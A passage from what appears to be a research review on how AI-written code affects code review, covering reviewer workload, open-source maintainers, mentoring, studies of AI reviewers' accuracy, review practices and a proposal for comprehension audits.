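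The wording of the question invited complaints, and the researchers don't treat the percentages from written answers as estimates of how common these experiences are. The survey also probably isn't independent of the one Rahman and colleagues reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Both surveys had 239 respondents from 31 countries, and both papers have the same lead author, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

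In many projects, no second person takes on the work of review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in public GitHub projects, the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. In those cases the job of checking stays with the author, however well they do it, and whoever maintains the code later has to deal with anything they missed.

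### Does the work fall on the most experienced people?

The most detailed test of this claim is *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), which studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft and used the launch of GitHub Copilot as a natural experiment. When Copilot began its limited preview in June 2021, it officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared projects and contributors using those languages with others using languages it didn't yet support, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022.

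Xu and colleagues compared 2,755 projects and, separately, 1,699 contributors. In the supported languages, projects received an estimated 4.3% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Authors also made 2.4% more follow-up changes after submitting, with the number of pull requests held constant. The researchers treat these extra changes as a sign that the first versions were worse.

To see who did the extra work, they sorted contributors into quarters by number of commits before Copilot arrived. They called the most active quarter "core contributors".

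| Estimated effect of Copilot | Least active quarter | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +43.5% | −19% |
| Pull requests submitted | +17.7% | No clear change |
| Pull requests reviewed | No clear change | +6.5% |
| Projects in which they reviewed | No clear change | +5.4% |

This looks like the shift that developers describe, with newcomers writing more and the most active contributors reviewing more and writing less. But the 6.5% rise in reviews isn't statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086), and the data are compatible with anything from a 1% fall to a 14% rise. The evidence that core contributors reviewed in more projects is stronger (p = 0.006).

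The extra reviewing seems far too small to explain the fall in core contributors' own coding. The paper estimates that each of them reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits.

Regression to the mean could explain some of the fall in coding. People who are unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and people who are unusually quiet tend to become busier. The paper's equation appears to compare each quarter of contributors with the whole comparison group, instead of with equally active people in it, so it wouldn't remove this effect. The estimates for commits fall steadily from the least active quarter to the most active, as we would expect from regression to the mean. But this effect wouldn't easily explain why core contributors reviewed more, so the modest rise in reviewing is more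 believable than the large fall in coding.

Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) also studied Copilot, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, but found that core developers' contributions rose more than those of peripheral developers. This conflicts with the idea that AI pulled core developers away from coding. The two studies agree more about review. Song and colleagues found that projects needed 8% more time to coordinate the integration of code, and that this time rose more for code from peripheral developers. Someone who knew the project presumably spent some of that time helping to fit the code in, though some of it may have been waiting.

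Both studies concern a tool that suggested code as people typed. An agent can now write an entire pull request, so the effect could be much larger today. It could also be smaller if agents make fewer mistakes than a novice with Copilot did. Xu and colleagues write of a "shrinking pool" of experts but didn't measure whether the number of experts fell.

Newman and colleagues offer a more recent hint. Their interviewees had a median of 14 years' experience, compared with 10 for survey respondents, and most had unusually heavy review loads. The interviewees complained of authors who repeated mistakes, ignored comments and didn't respect their time. More survey respondents said each of these problems had become less common than said it had become more common. The researchers suggest that heavy reviewers may run into such authors more often, in which case a random sample would understate what a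 few senior people put up with. But they recruited most interviewees from two code collections, one of which has a lot of old code, where AI does worse, so the difference might come from the code rather than seniority.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* found no clear difference between experienced reviewers and others in how they communicated about AI work or how reluctant they were to accept it without an explanation. This doesn't settle who does the work, because a senior reviewer can be no warier than a junior one and still receive most of the requests. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of reviewers grew by half, so at least some of the work went to people who hadn't been reviewing before.

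The recent surveys therefore support a shift of work from authors to reviewers. Only the Copilot studies offer direct evidence of a shift towards experienced developers, and their findings conflict on part of it. In those studies, "experienced" means active in the project, not senior in a company. A company could learn more from its own records by comparing the hours that people at each job level spent on review before and after it adopted AI.

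### Volunteer maintainers

Employees are paid for the time they spend reviewing, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and in most projects anyone can send them work. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI-produced work they receive to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests.

They took 294 popular projects and used activity from 2023 and 2024 to forecast what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 more a week in total. The share of pull requests that projects merged was about 1% lower than forecast overall. For one-time contributors, people who had sent a project exactly one pull request or report, it was 18% lower, a fall from roughly 50% to 40%.

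One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the extra 520 pull requests a week, or about one more per project every three months, although maintainers often blame people who send one AI-written change and disappear. Nearly all the rest came from people who had contributed more than once. One-time contributors added to the load mainly because maintainers turned down more of what they sent. On these estimates, the projects left about 50 more of these contributors' pull requests unmerged each week, and reviewing a change that is then rejected takes a maintainer's time without adding any code to the project.

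These averages are modest compared with claims of a "flood", although some projects had a much steeper rise. Kibana, a tool for displaying data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. But Kibana is developed by a company, Elastic, and the sample includes several other company-backed projects, so the figures don't separate volunteers from paid staff. Nobody measured maintainers' hours either. Afroz and colleagues also couldn't observe who used AI and had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 may have caused some of the difference.

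The evidence of exhaustion comes from maintainers' own accounts. On a mailing list for open-source mentors, one person reported that several groups within the Python community were taking a year off from mentoring because of burnout. Another said that their project had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), Baltes, Cheong and Treude analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found similar complaints, including one from a team whose six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day. Because the researchers chose discussions that used the phrase "AI slop", the posts show how the problem affects people who have it but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

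*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) counted the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. The number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Some maintainers pointed to concrete faults, such as code that wouldn't build, while others gave reasons closer to "looks AI to me". The fall after May could mean that submissions improved, that projects tightened their rules or that maintainers stopped bothering to label slop.

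Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce volunteers' review work. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people who found security flaws in it, after the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. By October, according to Baltes and colleagues, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg said that reports of invented flaws had largely disappeared. But accurate reports written with AI still arrived in large numbers, and were often hundreds of lines long. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs.

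These were reports of flaws, not proposed changes, but someone who knows the project has to read both. Ten accurate reports of the same bug take longer to deal with than one and provide almost no additional information.

### What happens to mentoring

Experienced developers have also used review to teach. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, one of the clearest results in the study. An interviewee who used to see review as a way to build good engineers said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs."

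Other reviewers describe the same change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 54 of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about communication said that reviewing AI work was more transactional or involved less teaching. Rahman and colleagues asked people to rank eight review activities by how much time each took. For AI work, running the code ranked higher and writing feedback ranked lower. These rankings are relative, so they don't show whether reviewers spent fewer minutes on feedback.

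Part of the reason may be that mistakes now reveal less about the author. Suppose a newcomer submits a second function for turning a time into a phrase. If they wrote it by hand, they probably didn't know about the first one, and the reviewer can show them where to find shared functions. If an AI wrote it, the newcomer may know where to find them but not have read the AI's code. They may also put the reviewer's explanation into the next prompt without learning from it. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to see from a patch what had confused its author, and complained that AI had "smeared" these gaps in understanding.

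Baltes and colleagues warn that the future supply of experienced reviewers depends on juniors learning to review. If juniors get fewer explanations, they may learn less about how the system fits together, and some years from now fewer people may be able to catch errors like the faulty mail fix. The surveys support only the start of this reasoning, and mostly from the reviewer's side. None of these studies measured what juniors learned or followed them until they became senior reviewers, so the predicted shortage is conjecture.

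In Newman and colleagues' survey, 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, and 38% disagreed. Among those asked how they used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a change or guide their reading. A junior who can ask an AI how two modules interact might learn the system faster than one who waits for a busy colleague's comment, or might accept the answer and learn little. The survey doesn't show which happens more often.

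Open-source projects that shut newcomers out to protect their maintainers also risk having no one to replace those maintainers later. One mentor told the mailing list that their project had stopped assigning tasks to contributors. Afroz and colleagues point out that newcomers take a long time to become long-term contributors, so such a project could look healthy for years while the shortage develops. This is also a prediction, since their data end in December 2025.

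In Newman and colleagues' survey, 209 respondents (8%) began reviewing code only after AI started writing it. The researchers say it is largely unknown whether such reviewers build the same knowledge of a codebase as those who started earlier. One test would be to plant faults that only someone who knows the product could notice. These reviewers' results could then be compared with those of colleagues who took a similar test before AI, when they had the same number of years in the job. Few companies are likely to have those earlier results, so researchers may have to follow today's juniors instead and compare those who get regular teaching in review with those who don't.

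## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

If experienced reviewers are short of time, AI could do some of the reviewing. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI came to review most pull requests. But in the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up. AI review could still be useful if it finds faults that people would miss.

### How an AI reviewer works

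An AI reviewer usually receives the change, a copy of the project and some statement of what the change is for, such as the original problem report or the author's description. Many reviewers can also search the project's files and run its code. The reviewer returns either a verdict on the whole change or a list of comments for people to read.

AI reviewers read much more than they run code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did while reviewing. Reading and searching made up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. Running the code can reveal faults, though. In one review, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, tried a video downloader on them, and found that the downloader could identify the video on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

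A model that reviews its own code may bring the same assumptions to the review. For example, the refund function refuses requests after 30 days because many shops have that limit. Another copy of the model that wrote it has learned the same things about shops, so it will probably find the limit normal. The author's description of the code can also mislead a model from a different company. Yang and colleagues describe a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, that didn't do what a comment in the code and the pull request's description said it was meant to do. Every model approved the faulty line.

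### Plausible but wrong patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang tested whether an AI reviewer could stop bad patches that tests let through. They took 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Using stricter tests and a later check of every patch, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

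Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could write and run their own tests but had no internet access. They were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so they couldn't reject one for untidy structure.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches refused at low / medium / high effort |
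|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

At high effort, Opus had a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, which gives a d' of about 1.7. It was therefore about as good at telling good work from bad as the hypothetical reviewer who caught 80% of bad work and refused 20% of good work, but it needed much more evidence before it refused anything. At low effort its d' was about 1.1, so extra effort seems to have improved its judgment, not just made it more willing to refuse. These values are rough because Opus refused only two correct patches at each setting.

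About one in six of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter tests. At that rate, screening with Opus at high effort would cut the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 17% to 9%, for about 12 cents a review. This makes it a cheap and useful filter, but Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting reliably blocks wrong patches.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewer may have treated the defect as outside what the problem report required, and it may sometimes have been right. An AI model compared the tests with the reports and judged that the report clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32, so part of its 45% acceptance rate may reflect disagreement about the task. Without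 the 32 doubtful patches, too few remain to show that more effort helps.

Opus had also memorized many of Django's official fixes. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that weren't already in the reports. This didn't make it a better reviewer. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it had memorized the whole fix and 31% when it had memorized only part. It may have compared the patches with the memorized fix instead of the report, though the problems with fully memorized fixes could also have been harder to review.

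Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Claude models also decided which reviews had named the defect, and no person checked those decisions. The researchers relabeled 11 of the 90 patches after the reviews were in, but their main conclusions were the same with the original labels. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that runs an AI review before code goes into a project, and Zhang belongs to the same venture, though the results do little to promote the product.

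### Bugs in real projects

Yang and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark from bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the open-source tasks and missed it in the rest, where somebody found it later. An AI agent reviews the original change without being told that it contains a bug, and succeeds if one of its top five comments identifies the bug.

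Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed, or 72% overall, at about $3 a review. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, caught 48% overall. So AI reviewers can find bugs that people miss. If the original reviewers had worked alongside Opus 5 and been just as careful, together they would have caught 82% of the bugs, which is the 50% the reviewers caught plus 64% of the rest.

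The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and the researchers didn't check whether the comments that failed to identify the known bug were correct. The benchmark also includes only bugs that someone has already found.

The table shows what made the agents more or less likely to catch a bug, with the other factors held constant.

| Feature of the bug or change | Odds of catching the bug are multiplied by |
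|---|---|
| Bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.6 |
| Bug is severe | 1.9 |
| Change mixes more kinds of material, such as code, tests and settings | 0.8 |
| Change is larger | 0.6 |
| Change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.5 |
| Bug affects ease of use instead of function | 0.5 |

Suppose an agent catches 60% of the bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines. Its odds of catching one are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.6 gives 3.9, so it would catch about 80% of comparable bugs that are visible. To find bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines, a reviewer needs to know the project, read other files or run the program.

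Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. In those codebases, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but that difference explained only about a fifth of the performance gap.

Agents usually opened the right file but often missed the bug in it. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 96% of runs and commented on that file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

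### Does it help to use a different model?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 43% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%.

This looks like evidence that separate instances of Claude share blind spots. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the stronger reviewer. A small Gemini model did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Claude's reviews are also hard to verify because their records contain no raw output.

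A different model can even do harm if it is allowed to edit the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a July 2026 comparison, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 revise their own and each other's drafts. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports these results:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
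| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own failures, so a reviewer can help even when it is the same model as the writer. Claude was the stronger writer on these tasks, and neither reviewer improved Claude's drafts.

Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. Song cites a 2025 analysis in which Kim and colleagues compared models' answers on benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common.

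Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found AI review much less reliable than Shen and colleagues did. Models judging finished code without being told who wrote it were right 53% of the time. Opus at high effort averaged 74% across wrong and correct patches in Shen's test, so the result depends heavily on the task and setup. A trustworthy outside check was more useful. When agents worked through a series of 20 requests and were told only that a request had failed, one repair attempt after each failure raised the share of series they completed from 51% to 59%.

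AI already reviews a good deal of AI code, often code written by the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (August 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). In more than four-fifths of those cases, a reviewer came from the same product as the agent that wrote the code. The median time to a first AI review was under five minutes.

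Three of the four products the study compared wrote 58–65% more comments per pull request on their own work than on other products' work. This doesn't suggest that they were more lenient with their own work, but the pull requests may have differed in size and kind. The study can't show whether the comments were correct, and one product may use several models, so it doesn't settle whether AI authors and reviewers share blind spots.

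### Do AI comments help human reviewers?

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, first posted in 2024, reports the most direct test. In the experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted faults. They reviewed some programs without help, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and the rest starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

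| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers found 50% without help, so if they had searched just as well with GPT-4's review, and independently of it, the two together should have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). They found only 50%, because they concentrated on the places GPT-4 had flagged and found few other planted faults. The additional issues they reported were mostly minor. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

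The differences in time weren't statistically significant, but even the complete review showed no sign of saving time. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Newer tools find far more than GPT-4 did, and they rank their findings well. In Yang's benchmark, 89% of the bugs that agents identified were among their first three comments. Developers reported nearly everything in the complete review, so detection should rise as AI reviews improve, but reviewers may not save time. Because the complete review had no gaps, it didn't test how well people search for the one serious fault that a good AI review has missed. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 tools.

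People can also improve AI reviews by removing false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarizes 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues, in which models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than unaided people did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person and a model working together reported fewer of these than the model alone.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, run in 2025, that tested whether explanations make people trust AI reviews. Its 34 participants saw nine real code changes, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. They agreed with 67% of the recommendations when they saw only the verdict, 89% when they also saw the AI's reasons, and 77% when they saw the reasons and detailed notes attached to the code.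 They reported the most trust in the version with detailed notes, although they agreed more often when they saw the reasons without the notes.

Because all nine recommendations matched what the project had decided, greater agreement also meant more correct decisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have caught a wrong recommendation. The reasons that persuaded them might also have persuaded them to accept a wrong one. The radiologists in the mammography experiment did much worse when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

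At work, developers often ignore AI comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a code change, while the rate for valid AI comments ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool. Results vary between workplaces. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a company where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close.

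Some of the ignored comments were probably not worth reading. Newman and colleagues asked developers about problems with AI review. Of those who answered, 53% reported overly long or complex comments, and 39% reported too many comments. Wrong comments often came from missing context. 32% of the developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, and 28% said it lacked code or documents outside the change.

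### Is AI review better at faults within parts?

Indirect evidence suggests that AI reviewers are worse at catching whole-level failures than local ones. Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. They found that agents were much more likely to catch a bug they could see in the changed lines. Bugs that depend on other files or on knowledge of the product are close to what this report calls whole-level failures, though some are ordinary faults that show up only when the program runs.

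Yang and colleagues found that people were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were relatively better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. They don't report a difference for bugs that are invisible in the changed lines, so we can't conclude that people are better at finding those. An agent can search a whole project for an existing function in seconds, a search that a busy person may never do.

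These tests largely leave out duplication and crowding. Yang and colleagues filtered out comments about style, naming and reorganizing code, so Spatie's two copies of one function wouldn't have counted as a bug. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers not to reject a patch for such issues. Even when an AI reviewer comments on a change as a whole, people may not act on it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that developers ignored most of these comments and responded more often to comments on particular lines.

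Some developers now build tools that directly check whether a code change does what was intended. The tool described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* predicts the intent behind a change, generates a description from the code, and scores how much the two differ. This could expose well-written code that does the wrong thing, if the predicted intent is right.

The faulty mail fix would be hard for any of these reviewers to catch. An agent's odds of spotting a new bug roughly halve when the change is itself a bug fix, and the harm here wasn't visible in the changed lines. A reviewer that compared the code with the problem report would have found that they matched.

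## Which changes to submitting and reviewing work help?

AI reviewers can take over some of the checking, but the faulty mail fix would probably have passed their review too. Teams can also change what authors do before they submit work and how people review it. None of the studies below measured whether such a change makes work less likely to fail as a whole, and for most changes the best evidence is that developers say they help.

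| When | Change | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Author reviews the work first | Practitioners' reports |
| Before submission | Author states the purpose | Practitioners' reports |
| Before submission | Author shows that the work does its job | Practitioners' reports |
| Before submission | Author can explain the work | Practitioners' reports |
| Before submission | Project sets rules for AI contributions | Field data, correlation only |
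| During review | Author splits the work into smaller changes | One small experiment, mostly without benefit |
| During review | Reviewer judges the whole before the parts | Two eye-tracking studies, indirect |
| During review | Reviewer matches depth to risk | Practitioners' reports |
| After review | Auditors check that people understand the work | Proposal only |

### What authors can do first

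Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies they had used or seen in use, and which two helped most. About 640 people answered. The table shows ten of the 14 strategies.

| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
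| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Change must be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
| Team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Reviewers learn how the author used AI and how well they understand the change | 18% | 10% |
| Company offers review training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
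| Team discusses its review culture | 22% | 3% |

These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues warn that reports of helpfulness don't show that a strategy works. A strategy may also rank low because few people have encountered it. Only 12% had seen training sessions, yet 10% put them in their top two.

Review before submission also ranked first in a separate question about AI review, where 69% of respondents had used or seen it. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting, then runs it again to see whether they did. Reviewing before submission should remove many faults in the changed lines. It is less likely to catch a misfit, because an author who doesn't know how people read their mail won't think to check that. Newman and colleagues also doubt that it will free reviewers to consider design, since authors and reviewers look at a change differently.

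A statement of purpose helps with this kind of fault. For the refund function that refuses requests after 30 days, one sentence saying whether the company has a 30-day policy would let a reviewer judge whether the limit is correct. But an AI can write a convincing purpose for code that already exists, so the statement is more useful if a person writes it before the AI starts. The same manager asks for a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it, and keeps the plan with the change. In the survey, however, 44% agreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed.

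Authors usually offer passing tests as evidence that their work is sound. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 remedies. Tighter automatic checks ranked first, with 73% saying they were likely or very likely to adopt them. Such checks take little effort to run, but maintainers in METR's study refused more than half of the AI changes that had already passed the tests. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* wanted evidence beyond automatic checks. For the mail fix, the author could have opened an ordinary mailbox before and after the change and compared the results.

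Some projects also expect authors to explain their work. Ghostty, a terminal program, tells people not to contribute if they can't explain, without help from AI, what their changes do and "how they interact with the greater system" (quoted in Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). The rule is unusual because it mentions how a change fits with the rest of the program. An author could memorize an AI's explanation, so a reviewer learns more by asking something the description doesn't cover, such as what else uses the changed function.

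In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 67% of respondents were likely to require some proof of understanding. Only 43% were likely to judge a contributor's plan before or instead of the code, although doing so would expose a poor fit before anyone had built it. Afroz and colleagues class judging plans as high effort, whereas the two most popular remedies take little effort.

### Rules for AI contributions

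Many open-source projects now put such expectations in writing. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found that 245 (12%) had a policy on AI contributions. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organizations, for a total of 281.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 83.3% |
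| Forbids AI-written code | 14.9% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing | 67.3% |
| Requires authors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human author accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |

Robles and German (2026) argue in *You can contribute if you* that AI has made it harder for maintainers to judge a contributor's effort and competence. Many of the projects' rules for AI contributions rely on a promise from the author instead, while others limit what maintainers have to read. In 91 cases, a project warns that it may close poor AI submissions with little or no review, and in 39 it threatens to ban the people who send them. The Kilo Code project, which develops a coding tool, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once.

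Ghostty asks that each pull request relate to an issue the maintainers have already accepted, so they can reject an unwanted feature before reading its code. The web browser project Ladybird accepts no pull requests from outsiders, though *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that the policy doesn't show that AI is the only reason for it.

There is little evidence on what the rules achieve. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure, richer discussion in review and different code quality. The policies may not have caused these differences, because projects that write a policy may also put more effort into review. More disclosure may not improve decisions either, since labeling code as AI-written had no detectable effect on approvals in the experiments described earlier.

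The policies are also very new. Of the 92 policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, projects created 84 in 2026 and had already revised about half of all 92. The strictest policies may also keep out future maintainers.

### Splitting work into smaller changes

Reviewers often complain that AI changes are too large, and the usual advice is to split them. *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (di Biase and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students, who each reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The changes gave one enemy new behavior and moved a method that all the enemies used into shared code. Half the participants received the changes in one pull request and half in two. The researchers planted three faults, so each group of 14 could have reported 42 in total.

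| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Because the researchers ran many tests without adjusting for their number, even that result could be due to chance. Splitting didn't help participants find more faults, work faster or understand the change better.

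The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and 100 lines is not much to read. Tao and Kim's earlier study, which di Biase and colleagues tried to replicate, found that students did review tasks better when changes were separated, and took about the same time. Splitting may help more with a change of 2,000 lines, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

Splitting a change into smaller pull requests can also hide failures in how its parts fit together. A change with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts. If the author divides it into four pull requests of five parts, each contains 10 pairs, so 40 pairs sit inside a single pull request. The other 150, or 79%, are split between two pull requests, and a reviewer who reads one pull request at a time never sees both parts of such a pair together. The two changes in the first section failed this way. Each was sound alone, but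 one used a helper function that the other renamed.

The loss is smaller if the author keeps interdependent parts together. A team could also give the whole series to one reviewer and have that person try the combined result before release. Both precautions seem sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Judging the whole before the parts

Google's guide already tells reviewers to ask whether a change makes sense before they read its details. Some indirect evidence supports this order. Di Biase and colleagues describe a 2006 eye-tracking study in which reviewers who spent too little time reading through all the code before examining individual lines took longer to find faults. A 2012 replication found the same pattern. But the participants chose how to read, so better reviewers may simply be more likely to read everything first.

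The same order can work for a report. In an invented example, a town council asks whether its library should open on Sundays. The council can spend at most $50,000 a year and wants a comparison with longer weekday evening hours. An employee submits a ten-page AI-written report that recommends opening on Sundays.

1. Before opening the report, the reviewer writes down what the council has to decide and what it needs to know: the cost, the likely demand, the staffing and how weekday evenings compare. The list comes first because a tidy report can make it hard to think of what is missing.
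2. The reviewer reads the recommendation, then skims the report and sums up each page in one line. No page covers weekday evenings, which is an omission. Three pages describe the benefits of libraries, which is crowding.
3. The reviewer traces the recommendation back to the findings behind it. Page 5 puts the cost at $46,800, for three staff at $300 each on 52 Sundays. Page 8, on safety, says that the building can't open with fewer than four staff. Four would cost $62,400, which is over the limit.
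4. Only now does the reviewer check individual facts, starting with those that could change the decision, such as the pay rate and the safety rule.

The multiplication on page 5 and the safety rule on page 8 are both correct, so someone checking one page at a time could approve both. The reviewer can return the report after the third step without checking footnotes on pages that the employee will have to rewrite. If the report had passed the first three steps, the reviewer would still have needed the fourth, because an invented source like those in the Deloitte report could pass them too.

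### Matching depth to risk

Few reviewers have time to do this for everything. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 36% of respondents said they assessed a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it, and 57% said they concentrated on selected parts. Respondents who used these strategies found them about equally helpful, and the researchers couldn't reliably rank one above the other.

People can misjudge risk because a short repair to a known problem, such as the mail fix, looks safe. But a change's size is a poor guide to how many people rely on the affected part, how soon someone would notice a fault, or how easily the team could undo it. A reviewer who asked those questions would have had reason to look closely at any change to how people read mail. The same questions would justify reviewing the library report more carefully than a summary of last week's meeting.

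### Auditing what people understand

All these measures apply to a single piece of work, but a team can also lose its understanding of a system over hundreds of approved changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a check on this for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model, which might include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. After studying it, they would call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes. The team would have to explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. Team members could divide this knowledge among themselves, as long as at least one of them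 understood each important aspect. If the team failed, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until the team had filled the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

Auditors would sample the work. If a fraction f of contributions would fail and auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

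1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, but if only one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The calculation assumes that an audit always detects a lack of understanding.

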